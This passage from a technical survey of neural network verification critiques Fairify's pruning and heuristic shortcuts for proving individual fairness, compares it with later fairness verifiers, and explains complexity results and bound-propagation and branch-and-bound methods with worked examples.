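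Algorithm 2 prunes a network for a given region of inputs without using the rule to be checked. The pruned network gives exactly the same score as the original for every input in the region, so a rule about scores or decisions there holds for both networks or neither. This applies to rules about single runs, rules about pairs, and comparisons between two different networks that are pruned separately. The inputs must stay inside the region. In a robustness check, the permitted change can move an input near the edge out of the region, so the developer must compute the limits for a region enlarged by the size of that change. The method also depends on ReLU units, because a hidden unit with a sigmoid never outputs exactly zero and Fairify could not delete it.

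Fairify could prune more if it treated the two applicants separately. Algorithm 2 produces one network per region, and that network has to be valid for both applicants. In the region with interview scores 4 and 5 and up to one year of experience, the second hidden unit has an upper limit of −0.4 for women and 0.3 for men. The combined limit is 0.3, so the unit stays in both copies, although it could be removed from the woman's. Kim and colleagues compute the limits for each group separately.

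### The solver query for each unit

If a unit's bounds lie on both sides of zero, Algorithm 2 uses the SMT solver to check whether the unit is always inactive. The query includes the bounds on the previous layer's values but no equations for earlier layers. Biswas and Rajan report that these queries find inactive units that the interval bounds missed.

As printed, the queries cannot remove any unit that the interval bounds leave in place. The interval formula gives the exact maximum of a weighted sum when each value can vary freely between its limits, and the query lets the values vary the same way. If a unit's upper limit is 0.3, the solver can always find values that produce 0.3, so the unit stays. Restricting the inputs to whole numbers makes no difference, because the region's limits are whole numbers.

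A query could prove more than the interval formula if it included the equations of the earlier layers. Take the region with interview scores 4 and 5 and any amount of experience. The first hidden unit lies between 8 and 16.5 and the second between 0 and 1.9, so the interval formula gives a lower limit for y of 0.2 × 8 − 1.9 = −0.3. The true minimum is 1.0, because the first unit is 8 only for someone with no experience and the second is 1.9 only for someone with five years. If y were a hidden unit in a deeper network, Algorithm 2 would keep its case split, and the printed query would not remove it. A query with the equations for both hidden units would prove that y is always on. Kim and colleagues' intervals also prove this, because they are computed by passing each limit through the network as a formula in the inputs.

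The software may use a stronger query than the paper prints, which would explain the reported gain. The printed postcondition is that the unit's sum is below zero, so the solver must look for a violation, which is a sum of zero or more. If a developer passed the postcondition to the solver unchanged, UNSAT would identify the units whose sum is never negative, and Algorithm 2 would wrongly delete them.

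These queries are the slow part of pruning, although Biswas and Rajan report that the step took at most 10 seconds on each of their models. Kim and colleagues later tried Fairify on three networks with 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 hidden neurons, and it ran out of time or memory during pruning, before checking any regions. Anyone who reuses the method should measure how many units the queries remove. If they follow the printed version, the queries will remove none and can be dropped without reducing the pruning.

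### Deleting units that stayed off in a simulation

In the main experiment, the solver has a limit of 100 seconds per region. If it times out, Fairify runs Algorithm 3, which draws 1,000 simulated inputs uniformly from the attributes' ranges and runs the network on each. Fairify keeps every unit that switches on at least once. It deletes a unit that never switches on if the unit's "positive magnitude" is below the 5th percentile for the units in its layer that did. The solver then runs on the smaller network for up to another 100 seconds.

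The 5 per cent tolerance is meant as a second safeguard, but it is hard to see how, in the printed algorithm, it could keep any candidate from being pruned, because a unit that never switched on has no positive value to compare. Biswas and Rajan nevertheless report that positive magnitudes in the first hidden layer were at least ten times larger for non-candidates than for candidates, so the software probably measures something other than what the algorithm describes.

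If a unit stays off in a thousand simulated runs, that is weak evidence that it never switches on. A unit that is active for 0.3 per cent of inputs has about a 5 per cent chance of staying off in all thousand runs. In the census region with 176 billion profiles, such a unit would be active for more than 500 million of them. Biswas and Rajan found no loss of accuracy after this pruning, but accuracy on recorded people is little guide to profiles that are rare or absent in the data. This problem is more serious for a rule against rare behaviour, such as a harmful response to an unusual trigger, because the unit responsible may almost never switch on.

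After heuristic pruning, the solver's answer is about the pruned network. The developer can check a SAT result by running the original network on the pair, but an UNSAT result can't be checked this way and proves nothing about the original. Biswas and Rajan count these results together with those from sound pruning. In their main table, Fairify tried heuristic pruning on 182 regions and got an answer for 48 of them. That is a small share of the nearly 2,900 answers in total, but it can matter for a particular network. One of the census networks had seven UNSAT regions and no SAT ones, and three of the seven answers came from heuristic pruning, so only four regions have a proof for the network as trained.

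A sound alternative is to keep each doubtful unit but let its output be any number between zero and its upper limit, which also removes the case split. An UNSAT result would then prove the property for the original network, but a SAT result might be a false alarm.

### Deploying the pruned networks

Biswas and Rajan propose a different remedy, deploying the pruned networks. The lender's software would find the region an application belongs to and use that region's network, so the proof would be about the network that makes the decision.

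This would be less cumbersome than keeping 16,000 networks. Sound pruning doesn't change any decision, so the original network can handle every region where Fairify used only sound pruning. The lender would need only a list of the exceptions and the units to switch off in each. The original network would also have to handle the regions Fairify left undecided, without a guarantee, and the lender would need a new list after every retraining.

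The arrangement works for individual fairness because two applicants who differ only in race always fall in the same region, so the same network is used for both. It can fail for other rules, such as a rule that more income never turns an approval into a refusal. If the developer splits the regions at an income of $50,000, both networks may satisfy the rule within their own regions, yet the lower-income network may approve an applicant at $49,999 whom the other would refuse at $50,001. Blocks that share an edge no longer help, because the argument for them assumed that the same network is used on both sides.

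### A partitioning engine with its own proof

If a bug causes a verifier to drop a region of the input space, the output won't show that the region is missing. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem for VERAPAK, a neural network verifier that accepts different solvers as plug-ins. They rewrote its partitioning procedure in Dafny, a programming language that uses Z3 to check programs against stated conditions.

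VERAPAK chooses M attributes, usually the widest, and slices each into d equal parts, which gives dᴹ smaller regions. For example, a region with x from 0 to 10 and y from 0 to 8 becomes 16 regions if x and y are each cut into 4 parts. Davis and colleagues proved that the procedure always produces exactly this number, that the new regions lie inside the old one and overlap at most along their edges, and that their volumes add up to the original volume. They also proved that the main loop ends even if the plugged-in solvers never decide anything. This matters because VERAPAK, unlike Fairify, splits further only where a region needs it, and the splitting could otherwise go on forever.

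With conditions like these, Dafny would reject the loop in Fairify's printed algorithm, because no quantity in it decreases towards a stopping point. It would also reject the gaps between the blocks, because the blocks' volumes would not add up to the original volume.

The proof covers only the Dafny version, which uses exact real numbers, while VERAPAK is a Python program with rounded arithmetic. Davis and colleagues compare the two by running the Python code on many generated inputs and testing whether the proved conditions hold. These tests are evidence that the Python code meets the conditions, but they don't prove it. Davis and colleagues also assume that the plugged-in solvers are sound and that a library function sorts correctly. The guarantee of termination relies on the smallest gap between two floating-point numbers, 2⁻¹⁴⁹. Halving a range of width 10 could therefore continue for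 153 rounds, and no computer could follow every branch that far, so the guarantee is only theoretical.

For a relational rule, even a perfect partition of this kind is not enough. Davis and colleagues proved that no part of the input space is lost, but this does not ensure that the two members of a pair stay in the same region. VERAPAK cuts the widest attributes first, which could separate them if, for instance, the rule protects age in years. A developer who combined such an engine with Fairify's formula would also have to state and prove the condition on pairs.

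## What Fairify proved, and what later fairness verifiers changed

Biswas and Rajan tested the complete procedure on 25 networks that classify people from tables of attributes. Sixteen came from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share models, and nine from earlier research on fairness, including five from the developers of Libra. The networks are named after three datasets. BM networks use Bank Marketing (16 attributes) to predict whether a bank's client will take out a term deposit. GC networks use German Credit (20 attributes) to predict whether an applicant is a good credit risk. AC networks use Adult Census (13 attributes) to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000.

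The protected attribute was age for the bank networks, sex for the credit networks and race for the census networks. With 30 minutes for each network on a four-core desktop computer, Fairify settled 19 of the 25 networks. Z3 alone had settled one in 30-hour runs. When Biswas and Rajan doubled the time for the other six networks and made the regions smaller, Fairify settled three more.

### Violations found and regions proved

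All 22 answers were SAT, meaning that Fairify found a violating pair in each of these networks. It proved none of the 25 fair as a whole. The table shows its progress on seven of them in the 30-minute runs. Coverage is the share of all regions for which it reached SAT or UNSAT.

| Network | Neurons | Regions | Tried | SAT | UNSAT | UNKNOWN | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM6 | 35 | 510 | 510 | 156 | 354 | 0 | 100% |
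| GC3 | 23 | 201 | 201 | 195 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| GC4 | 24 | 201 | 201 | 2 | 199 | 0 | 100% |
| BM4 | 318 | 510 | 37 | 1 | 30 | 6 | 6.08% |
| AC9 | 12 | 16,000 | 741 | 399 | 342 | 0 | 4.63% |
| AC1 | 45 | 16,000 | 29 | 8 | 15 | 6 | 0.14% |
| AC11 | 40 | 16,000 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0% |

Only BM6, GC3 and GC4 reached full coverage, and every census network stayed below 5 per cent. The main reason is the number of regions rather than network size, since AC9 is one of the smallest networks in the set. At the average speed of these runs, Fairify would need about 11 hours to try every region of AC9, 12 days for AC1 and 37 days for AC11. If the remaining regions of AC11 are like the nine it tried, it would still have no answer after those 37 days.

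The regional results are more encouraging. Across the 25 networks, 1,735 of the 2,886 answers were UNSAT, although the few that came from heuristic pruning are not proofs. GC4 was closest to a complete proof, with only two SAT regions. Its accuracy is 70.67 per cent, but about 70 per cent of the people in the German Credit data are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would do almost as well. GC4 may be nearly fair mainly because it refuses few people.

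Fairify can prove individual fairness over the entire input space of some networks. Zhang and Sun ran it on networks whose starting weights they had chosen to make them fair, and it produced a complete proof on every dataset they used. These networks were at the start of training and had lower accuracy. The missing proofs in the original experiment are therefore due as much to the networks as to Fairify, because at least 22 of the original networks violate individual fairness.

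Of the 22 verdicts, the one for AC12 needs an extra check. In the longer run, Fairify reported three SAT regions for AC12, and three of its answers came from heuristic pruning, so all three counterexamples might apply only to a pruned network. Other tools have since found violations in the original AC12 network.

### Relaxed and targeted queries

Biswas and Rajan also wrote two ε-fairness queries and two targeted queries for each dataset, and gave each network up to an hour per query. One ε-fairness query tests whether a census network is fair with respect to race when two people count as similar even if their marital status differs. One targeted query tests whether the network is fair to people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. For both types of query, Fairify settled 21 networks on one query and 22 on the other, and every answer was again SAT.

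The relaxed verdicts were mostly predictable, because ε-fairness is the stricter rule and Fairify had already found violations of Definition 1 in 22 networks. The experiment shows that Z3 can handle the looser input condition. For the targeted queries, Fairify found a violation within the targeted group in every network where it reached a verdict. Those results were less predictable, because a network that is unfair to some people may still be fair to a particular group.

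Biswas and Rajan attribute the larger number of SAT results under ε-fairness to the stricter rule, but they also used smaller regions and longer runs. For one relaxed query on BM6, the number of SAT regions rose from 156 to 1,484, but the number of regions tried rose from 510 to 8,671, so the SAT share fell from 31 to 17 per cent.

### Intervals instead of a solver

FairQuant, by Kim and colleagues, checks the same rule as Fairify but doesn't use an SMT solver. For each region, it computes one interval that contains the scores of all women and another that contains the scores of all men. An attribute with five values would need five intervals.

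Take the hiring network over its whole input domain. For women, the sum inside h₁ is 2x₁ + 1.2x₃, which is always positive, so FairQuant passes it on unchanged. The sum inside h₂ is −0.2x₁ + 0.4x₃, which ranges from −1 to 1.8, so the unit is on for some women and off for others. A solver would split this into two cases. FairQuant encloses the unit's output between two straight lines instead. For a sum z with limits l < 0 < u, it uses

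λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l), where λ = u/(u − l).

Here λ is 1.8/2.8, or about 0.643. Since y = 0.2h₁ − h₂, the score then satisfies

0.528x₁ − 0.017x₃ − 0.643 ≤ y ≤ 0.528x₁ − 0.017x₃.

Over the whole domain, this places women's scores between −0.2 and 2.64. The same calculation for men gives −0.8 to 2.37.

If both intervals lie above 0 or both lie below it, everyone in the region gets the same decision, so the region is fair. If one lies above 0 and the other below, changing the applicant's gender always changes the decision, so the region is unfair throughout. In every other case, including this one, the region is undecided and FairQuant splits it in two.

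FairQuant chooses where to split by multiplying each attribute's range by the largest effect one unit of it could have on the score. The result is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the interview score and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience, so FairQuant splits the interview scores into 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. It proves the upper part fair, which settles 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40 per cent. The next split separates out a score of 3 and proves another 20 per cent fair. Since 24 of the 30 pairs get equal decisions, further splitting could raise the total to 80 per cent at most.

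Fairify fixes its regions in advance, so it may use as much computation on an easy part of the input space as on a difficult one. FairQuant splits a region only when the intervals are inconclusive. After 15 splits, it also tries up to ten random pairs in each undecided region and stops splitting that region if a pair violates the rule. Otherwise it stops after 20 splits, when a region covers about a millionth of the input space.

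### What the intervals give up

FairQuant's speed comes with a loss of precision that Kim and colleagues do not discuss. The two-copy formula requires both applicants to have the same interview score and experience, but FairQuant's intervals drop this requirement. They cover all the women and all the men in the region, so the test for fairness succeeds only if everybody there gets the same decision.

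A network that ignores gender and approves everyone whose income is above some threshold is fair. But any region that contains the threshold includes both approved and refused applicants, so both intervals contain 0 and the region stays undecided. Splitting the region shrinks the undecided part but doesn't remove it. If incomes can take any value, this happens with every network that approves some people and refuses others, because its score must equal 0 somewhere between them.

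FairQuant therefore cannot prove such a network fair over a continuous input space, however long it runs, although Fairify's formula can in principle. For whole-number inputs, this limitation disappears once the regions shrink to single profiles, but shrinking them that far is practical only when there are few profiles.

The same difficulty rules out a robustness verifier with a very large neighbourhood. FairQuant avoids most of it by using many small regions, and produces a percentage instead of a yes or no.

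### The rerun of Fairify

Kim and colleagues ran both tools on Fairify's 25 networks and on seven new ones, which predict reoffending from six attributes in the Compas dataset. The time limit was again 30 minutes. They protected age in the bank and credit data, gender in the census data and race in the Compas data, so the credit and census results do not exactly repeat those of Biswas and Rajan.

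Fairify found counterexamples in 20 of the 32 networks and FairQuant in all 32. The table gives the share of the input space that each tool proved fair and the time it took.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Fairify | FairQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM6 | 16 | 18 | 69.41% in 12 min | 96.44% in 0.44 s |
| GC3 | 20 | 9 | 2.98% in 8 min | 58.44% in 6.8 s |
| GC4 | 20 | 10 | 99.00% in 4 min | 99.65% in 0.29 s |
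| AC1 | 13 | 24 | 0.03% in 32 min | 90.68% in 3.2 s |
| AC5 | 13 | 128 | 0% in 33 min | 19.12% in 4 min |
| compas-7 | 6 | 10,000 | 0%, out of memory | 97.59% in 101 s |

The contrast on AC1 is mostly due to speed. Fairify ran out of time after trying a tiny fraction of its 16,000 regions. In the original experiment, which protected race, more than half of the AC1 regions it tried were UNSAT, so with more time its percentage would probably have been much higher. More time would not have helped on GC3, because Fairify tried all 201 regions and left only one undecided. It proved so little there because its regions were so large that almost every one contained a violation.

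FairQuant can leave most of the input space undecided even on small networks. It left 81 per cent undecided on AC5. On AC4, which has 200 hidden neurons, it took eight minutes and left 75 per cent undecided.

The 10,000-neuron result is less impressive than it looks because the input space is small. FairQuant found 15 counterexamples in compas-7, which make up 2.40 per cent of the input space, or 0.16 per cent each. The figures for the other six Compas networks have the same ratio, which implies that the input space contains only about 625 pairs. Running the network on every pair would settle the question in a few seconds at most. The experiment shows that the interval calculation can process a large network, but not that FairQuant can handle a large network and a large input space together.

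FairQuant performed very differently on two networks that each have 124 hidden neurons in five layers. It decided the whole input space of compas-2, which has six inputs, in 0.01 seconds. On AC7, which has 13 inputs, it took four minutes and left 68 per cent of the input space undecided.

### SAT regions and unfair regions

FairQuant's percentages show that much of a SAT region can be fair. In the rerun, 194 of GC3's 201 regions were SAT, yet FairQuant proved 58 per cent of the same input space fair. More than half of the space therefore consists of fair parts of Fairify's SAT regions.

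FairQuant classified no region as unfair in any of the original 25 networks, although it found 25,963 counterexamples in GC3 alone. Once random sampling finds a violation in a region, FairQuant stops splitting that region and counts all of it as undecided, so the lack of unfair regions doesn't show that violations are rare. For GC3, the violating share could be anything from almost nothing to 42 per cent.

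Sampling suggests that the true share is often near the bottom of such a range. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* estimates, from repeated samples of 100 people in the dataset, that changing a person's race changes AC5's decision in 2.48 per cent of cases. FairQuant's undecided share for gender was 81 per cent. The two figures concern different attributes and also count differently, because FairQuant gives every combination of attributes equal weight, including combinations that no applicant has. Kim and colleagues note that a user could weight the regions by how common the people in them are. A lender would need to do this before quoting the percentage as a share of its applicants.

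### Other ways to decide the same rule

*DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already combined adaptive splitting with a percentage. It merges two copies of the network, as PyFair's dual network does, and passes the result to an existing network verifier. The output condition requires both copies to give the same class the highest score, so it also works for networks with more than two classes. If two classes tie for the highest score, the condition fails, which may cause a false alarm but can't hide a violation.

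DeepGemini starts with the full input space. If the verifier proves a region fair, the region's size counts towards the fairness score. Otherwise DeepGemini records any counterexample and splits the region. Xie and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the attribute to split, including at random and by its influence on the output, but they split only unprotected attributes. This restriction avoids the risk that the two members of a pair will be separated, as they can be in Fairify's Algorithm 1.

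Because the two copies share inputs, DeepGemini can prove a region fair even if some people in it are approved and others refused, which FairQuant cannot do. However, DeepGemini is slower. Kim and colleagues point out that it was evaluated only on networks with up to about 250 hidden neurons, and *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also describes its scalability as limited. The older Libra, from Urban and colleagues, was even slower. According to Kim and colleagues, it needed several hours for a network with 20 hidden neurons, while FairQuant took five seconds on AC10, which also has 20.

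CertiFair, an earlier method by Khedr and Shoukry, differs from Fairify only in its solver. Benussi and colleagues, also working before Fairify, use a different solver and a different fairness rule, which compares scores instead of decisions. They also learn from data what "similar" means, for example with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how attributes vary together. Their optimisation program uses linear bounds on each unit, so its guarantee is sound but may be stricter than necessary.

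*FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) checks fairness more narrowly, for one recorded individual at a time. It changes the individual's protected attribute, optionally lets the numerical attributes vary by up to ε, and computes every score the network can produce for these inputs. The computation uses star sets, which describe a set of points by a centre, some directions and linear limits on how far to move in each direction. The result is the share of individuals in the sample for whom the decision can't change, and it doesn't cover anyone outside the sample.

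Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe the latest version of the software in *NNV3* and report newer results on Adult Census data. They used two networks of their own, a small one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and a medium one with a single layer of 50.

| Tolerance ε | Small: verified | Small: time per person | Medium: verified | Medium: time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0.78 s | 87% | 0.72 s |
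| 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 s | 86% | 2.64 s |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 s | 71% | 21.75 s |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 s | 27% | 98.70 s |

If the tolerance is zero and the protected attribute has two values, a verifier is unnecessary, because running the network twice per person gives the answer. A proof becomes useful when the other attributes can vary too, but the share of people proved fair then drops quickly because of the boundary problem that makes ε-fairness so strict. These percentages are not comparable with FairQuant's, which are shares of the input space rather than of a sample of people.

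### Newer results on Fairify's own networks

Two 2025 studies retested Fairify's original networks, and both mainly improved the search for violations. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* covers all 25 networks. Its search, which starts from recorded individuals, found violations in 23 of them, compared with 19 for Fairify. It found violations in five networks where Fairify had found none, including AC7 and AC11, on which Fairify had not reached a verdict even with doubled time. It found none in GC4, where Fairify had found one.

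The comparison favours the newer tool because it had more time. Fairify had 30 minutes per network, while the newer tool's search took ten hours on BM4 and 17 hours on GC5, where it found nothing. The BM4 result still shows why a search guided by the network's structure is worthwhile, since random sampling from the dataset had put BM4's violation rate at 0 per cent.

The same study also tested how well PyFair proves fairness. Its developers set every weight leading out of the protected attribute, age, to zero in the five credit networks. The weights alone then showed that all five were fair, because age could not affect the decision. PyFair proved only two of them fair within the 30-minute limit, one with just two seconds to spare. It failed on the other three because it still had to work through the on/off combinations in both copies of the network, even though corresponding units always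 have the same value. A verifier that first checked for identical units in the two copies would avoid this work.

Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, tested 20 of the networks, leaving out the credit ones. Their tool, HyFair, replaces Z3 with mixed-integer programming. A 0-or-1 variable records whether each ReLU unit is on, and the optimiser searches for the pair with the largest possible difference in score. HyFair found more violations than Fairify in 17 of the 20 networks. On AC1 it found the first violation in half a second on average, compared with 81 seconds for Fairify. Akash and colleagues also noticed that Z3's counterexamples tend to lie close together, while the optimiser's come from different parts of the input space, which would make them more useful to a developer repairing the network.

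HyFair's rule differs slightly from Fairify's. It counts a pair as a violation if the scores differ by more than 0.05, regardless of the decisions. Akash and colleagues say they took this threshold from Fairify, but Biswas and Rajan's definitions don't include one, and the 5 per cent setting in their paper controls heuristic pruning.

Akash and colleagues report that HyFair certified BM4 and BM7 as fair, but these proofs are doubtful because Biswas and Rajan, Kim and colleagues, and PyFair's developers all found violations in both networks. The different rule cannot explain the conflict for BM7. Akash and colleagues' results show that Fairify's counterexamples for this network spread the scores over four or five separate bands, each 0.05 wide, so some differences must exceed the threshold. The solver's 100-second limit may explain the conflict, since finding no violation in that time does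 not prove that none exists.

Their printed formula also has a problem with networks that have several outputs. It compares the highest output of one copy with the highest output of the other. If one applicant gets 0.9 for "approve" and 0.1 for "refuse", and the other gets the reverse, both maxima are 0.9 and the difference is zero, so the formula would miss a complete reversal of the decision. This doesn't affect the benchmark results, because those networks have a single output, but a developer who applied the formula to a multi-class network could get a false proof.

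### Keeping the rule and replacing the solver

DeepGemini, PyFair and FairQuant all keep Fairify's statement of the fairness rule, the three conditions of Definition 1, but none of them decides it with Fairify's fixed regions and pruning. Wurm gives a theoretical reason why such replacements are possible. An unmodified checker that only tests whether a ReLU network's outputs stay within given limits can also decide counterfactual fairness, once a separate program has translated the rule. Fukuda and colleagues are developing branch and bound that handles relational rules directly, with global robustness as their example.

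A developer with a different rule should therefore write it as Fairify does, as conditions on inputs and outputs, and choose the solver separately. The harder part is making sure that the new solver still answers the same question:

| Tool | What a positive result means |
|---|---|
| Fairify (with sound pruning), DeepGemini | No pair in this region violates the rule |
| FairQuant | Everyone in this region gets the same decision |
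| HyFair | No two scores differ by more than 0.05 |
| FairNNV | These recorded people get the same decision after the permitted changes |

FairQuant's condition is stronger than the rule, so it is safe to rely on, and its only drawback is that some fair regions stay undecided. A result from FairNNV is weaker than the rule because it covers only the people in the sample. HyFair's condition neither implies the rule nor follows from it. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 satisfy the condition even though the decisions differ, while scores of 0.7 and 0.9 violate it even though both applicants are approved.

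## How cost grows with the size and type of model

The leading network verifiers no longer use a general-purpose solver such as Z3. They combine bound propagation with branch and bound, usually on a GPU, and can prove rules about networks with millions of parameters. But most of these proofs cover only a small neighbourhood of one input. For a rule about the whole input space, the number of input variables often matters more than the number of parameters.

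### Why the worst case is exponential

A ReLU unit is undecided over a region if its weighted sum can be positive for some inputs there and negative for others. Only undecided units need case splits, so n of them give up to 2ⁿ combinations. A solver can check each combination quickly, but there may be too many to check. Katz and colleagues saw this when they ran Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, on the eight ACAS Xu queries that Z3 had failed to solve. Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it was fast whenever it could avoid case splits.

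Their proof of NP-completeness shows how a network can encode a logic puzzle. Take the condition "a or not b or c", where each letter is 0 (false) or 1 (true). A single ReLU unit is enough to compute

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)),

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The network computes one such y for every condition in the puzzle and adds them up. The query asks whether the sum can equal the number of conditions, and extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A program that could answer all such queries quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

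NP-completeness also requires that a violation be easy to check once found, which can be done by running the network on it. This argument works only if some violation can be written down with reasonably few digits. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proves this step, which an earlier argument had left out. There is no comparably easy way to check that no violation exists.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is hard in this sense even for a network with one hidden layer and a single output. A purely linear network, by contrast, is easy to verify because, as Wurm notes, each question about it becomes a linear program.

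Having few inputs helps more. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat surface in the input space, and a limited number of surfaces can divide a low-dimensional space into only so many parts. For one hidden layer of 50 units, the maximum is:

| Inputs | On/off combinations that can occur |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 2.4 million |
| 13 | 527 billion |
| 50 or more | 1.1 quadrillion (2⁵⁰) |

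For a network with ℓ layers, including the output layer, up to n units in each hidden layer and d inputs, the number of parts grows at most like n^((ℓ−1)d). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that going through these parts one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The paper also shows that verification is NP-hard even with one input if the network can have any number of layers, so having few inputs does not by itself make the problem easy.

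The same formula shows why relational rules take so much computation to verify. The two-copy encoding doubles the number of units, which multiplies n^d by 2^d for a network with one hidden layer. That is a factor of 32 with five inputs and 4,096 with twelve. If the two copies also have separate inputs, as in ε-fairness with a tolerance on every attribute, d doubles as well.

These limits describe the worst case, and trained networks are often much easier to verify. When Katz and colleagues verified the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks, they often had to split on only about 10 per cent of the units.

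### Bound propagation and branch and bound on two units

A small example shows how the current method works. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, use a layer that computes the sum and the difference of two inputs, each between −1 and 1. Putting a ReLU on both results gives the network

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
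- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the rule is that y always stays below 2.5. The true maximum is 2, so the rule holds, and the verifier has to prove it.

Interval bounds are the starting method that needs the least computation. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This limit is too high because h₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only if x₂ = −1. Fairify's pruning uses such intervals.

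CROWN, a bound-propagation method that most leading tools build on, keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs and, like FairQuant, encloses undecided units between straight lines. Here the upper line for a sum z is z/2 + 1, and replacing both units with their upper lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel and the limit falls from 4 to 3, but the proof needs a limit below 2.5. The verifier therefore branches. It picks an undecided unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases and computes the limit again for each:

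| Case | Upper limit on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Neither unit fixed | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | Split on h₁ |
| h₁ off | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | Proved |
| h₁ on | 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3 | Split on h₂ |
| h₁ on, h₂ on | 2x₁ ≤ 2 | Proved |
| h₁ on, h₂ off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | Proved |

Every branch now ends in a proof, so the rule holds for all inputs. The verifier did not have to split on h₂ when h₁ was off. In a large network, settling a case this early can avoid checking a very large number of combinations.

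If the rule had been that y stays below 1.5, the case with both units on would have remained unproved. No units are left to split in that case, and the score is exactly 2x₁, so the verifier can search for an input that breaks the rule, such as (1, 0), where y = 2. The method is complete for ReLU networks because branching can always continue until the network is linear.

α-β-CROWN, the tool that came first in the 2026 competition, adds two refinements. Its α values adjust the lines that bound a unit from below. For any slope α between 0 and 1, αz is never above ReLU(z), and the tool searches for the slopes that give the tightest result.

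The β values account for the constraints that the splits add. When both units are on, y = 2x₁, and the lowest value of 2x₁ over the whole square is −2, although a sum of two ReLU outputs cannot be negative. This bound is too low because it does not account for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both being at least zero in this case. Subtracting β times each of them from 2x₁ can only lower the value, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, it is 2x₁ − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 0, the exact minimum. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that without such a correction, splitting on a unit may not tighten the bounds at all.

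Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the general procedure as a queue of subproblems. The verifier takes one, computes a bound and, if the bound is not good enough, puts two smaller subproblems back. On five image networks, they recorded search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems. Since the bound nearly always improves with each split, they fixed several units at once and skipped the levels in between, which reduced the average running time by 17 to 30 per cent. The tree can still grow exponentially, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes tightening the bounds after each split as a way to slow that growth.

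A verifier can split the input range instead of a unit, as Fairify does with its regions and FairQuant does with its adaptive splits. Input splitting works well when there are few inputs, but unit splitting is better suited to images. The tool PyRAT, for example, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLU units on larger networks.

### What survives of SMT solving

An SMT solver such as Z3 combines a search engine, which chooses between the alternatives in the formula's "or" conditions, with a theory solver, which checks whether each choice is consistent with the formula's arithmetic. For a neural network, the alternatives are the on and off states of the units. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes branch and bound the same way, with a two-valued variable for each unit.

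NeuralSAT keeps this architecture but replaces the general theory solver with bound propagation for neural networks. It also keeps clause learning, which SMT solvers use to avoid repeating a failed search. Suppose the verifier has fixed eight units and finds that no violation is possible because of just two of those choices, unit 2 on and unit 5 off. It records the clause "unit 2 off or unit 5 on" and skips any later case that breaks it. Because the clause doesn't depend on the other six choices, it can rule out many branches elsewhere in the tree.

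Reluplex already used part of this idea. If a contradiction after eight nested splits came from the fifth, the solver could undo the last three at once. Clause learning has since spread beyond tools labelled as SMT solvers. α-β-CROWN's BICCOS extension does something similar, turning logical implications found in the search tree into extra constraints.

Marabou, which grew out of Reluplex, keeps a different feature of it. Reluplex temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, then corrects them. In one small example, Katz and colleagues ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5, and Reluplex finds the answer, 0.5, without splitting. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, Marabou 2.0 adds up the inconsistencies across all units and tries to reduce the total to zero, at which point it has found a solution.

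NeuralSAT came second in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and fourth in 2026. In 2026, it had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, 86 of them on one benchmark. Marabou did not take part in 2026. The network-specific bounds probably affect these tools' speed more than the choice between an SMT architecture and ordinary branch and bound.

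### What the 2026 competition solved

Ladner and colleagues tested 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. α-β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of them, vibecheck 92 per cent, PyRAT 79 per cent and NeuralSAT 78 per cent. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never branches, solved 46 per cent. It produced 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α-β-CROWN. Some of the gap is because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

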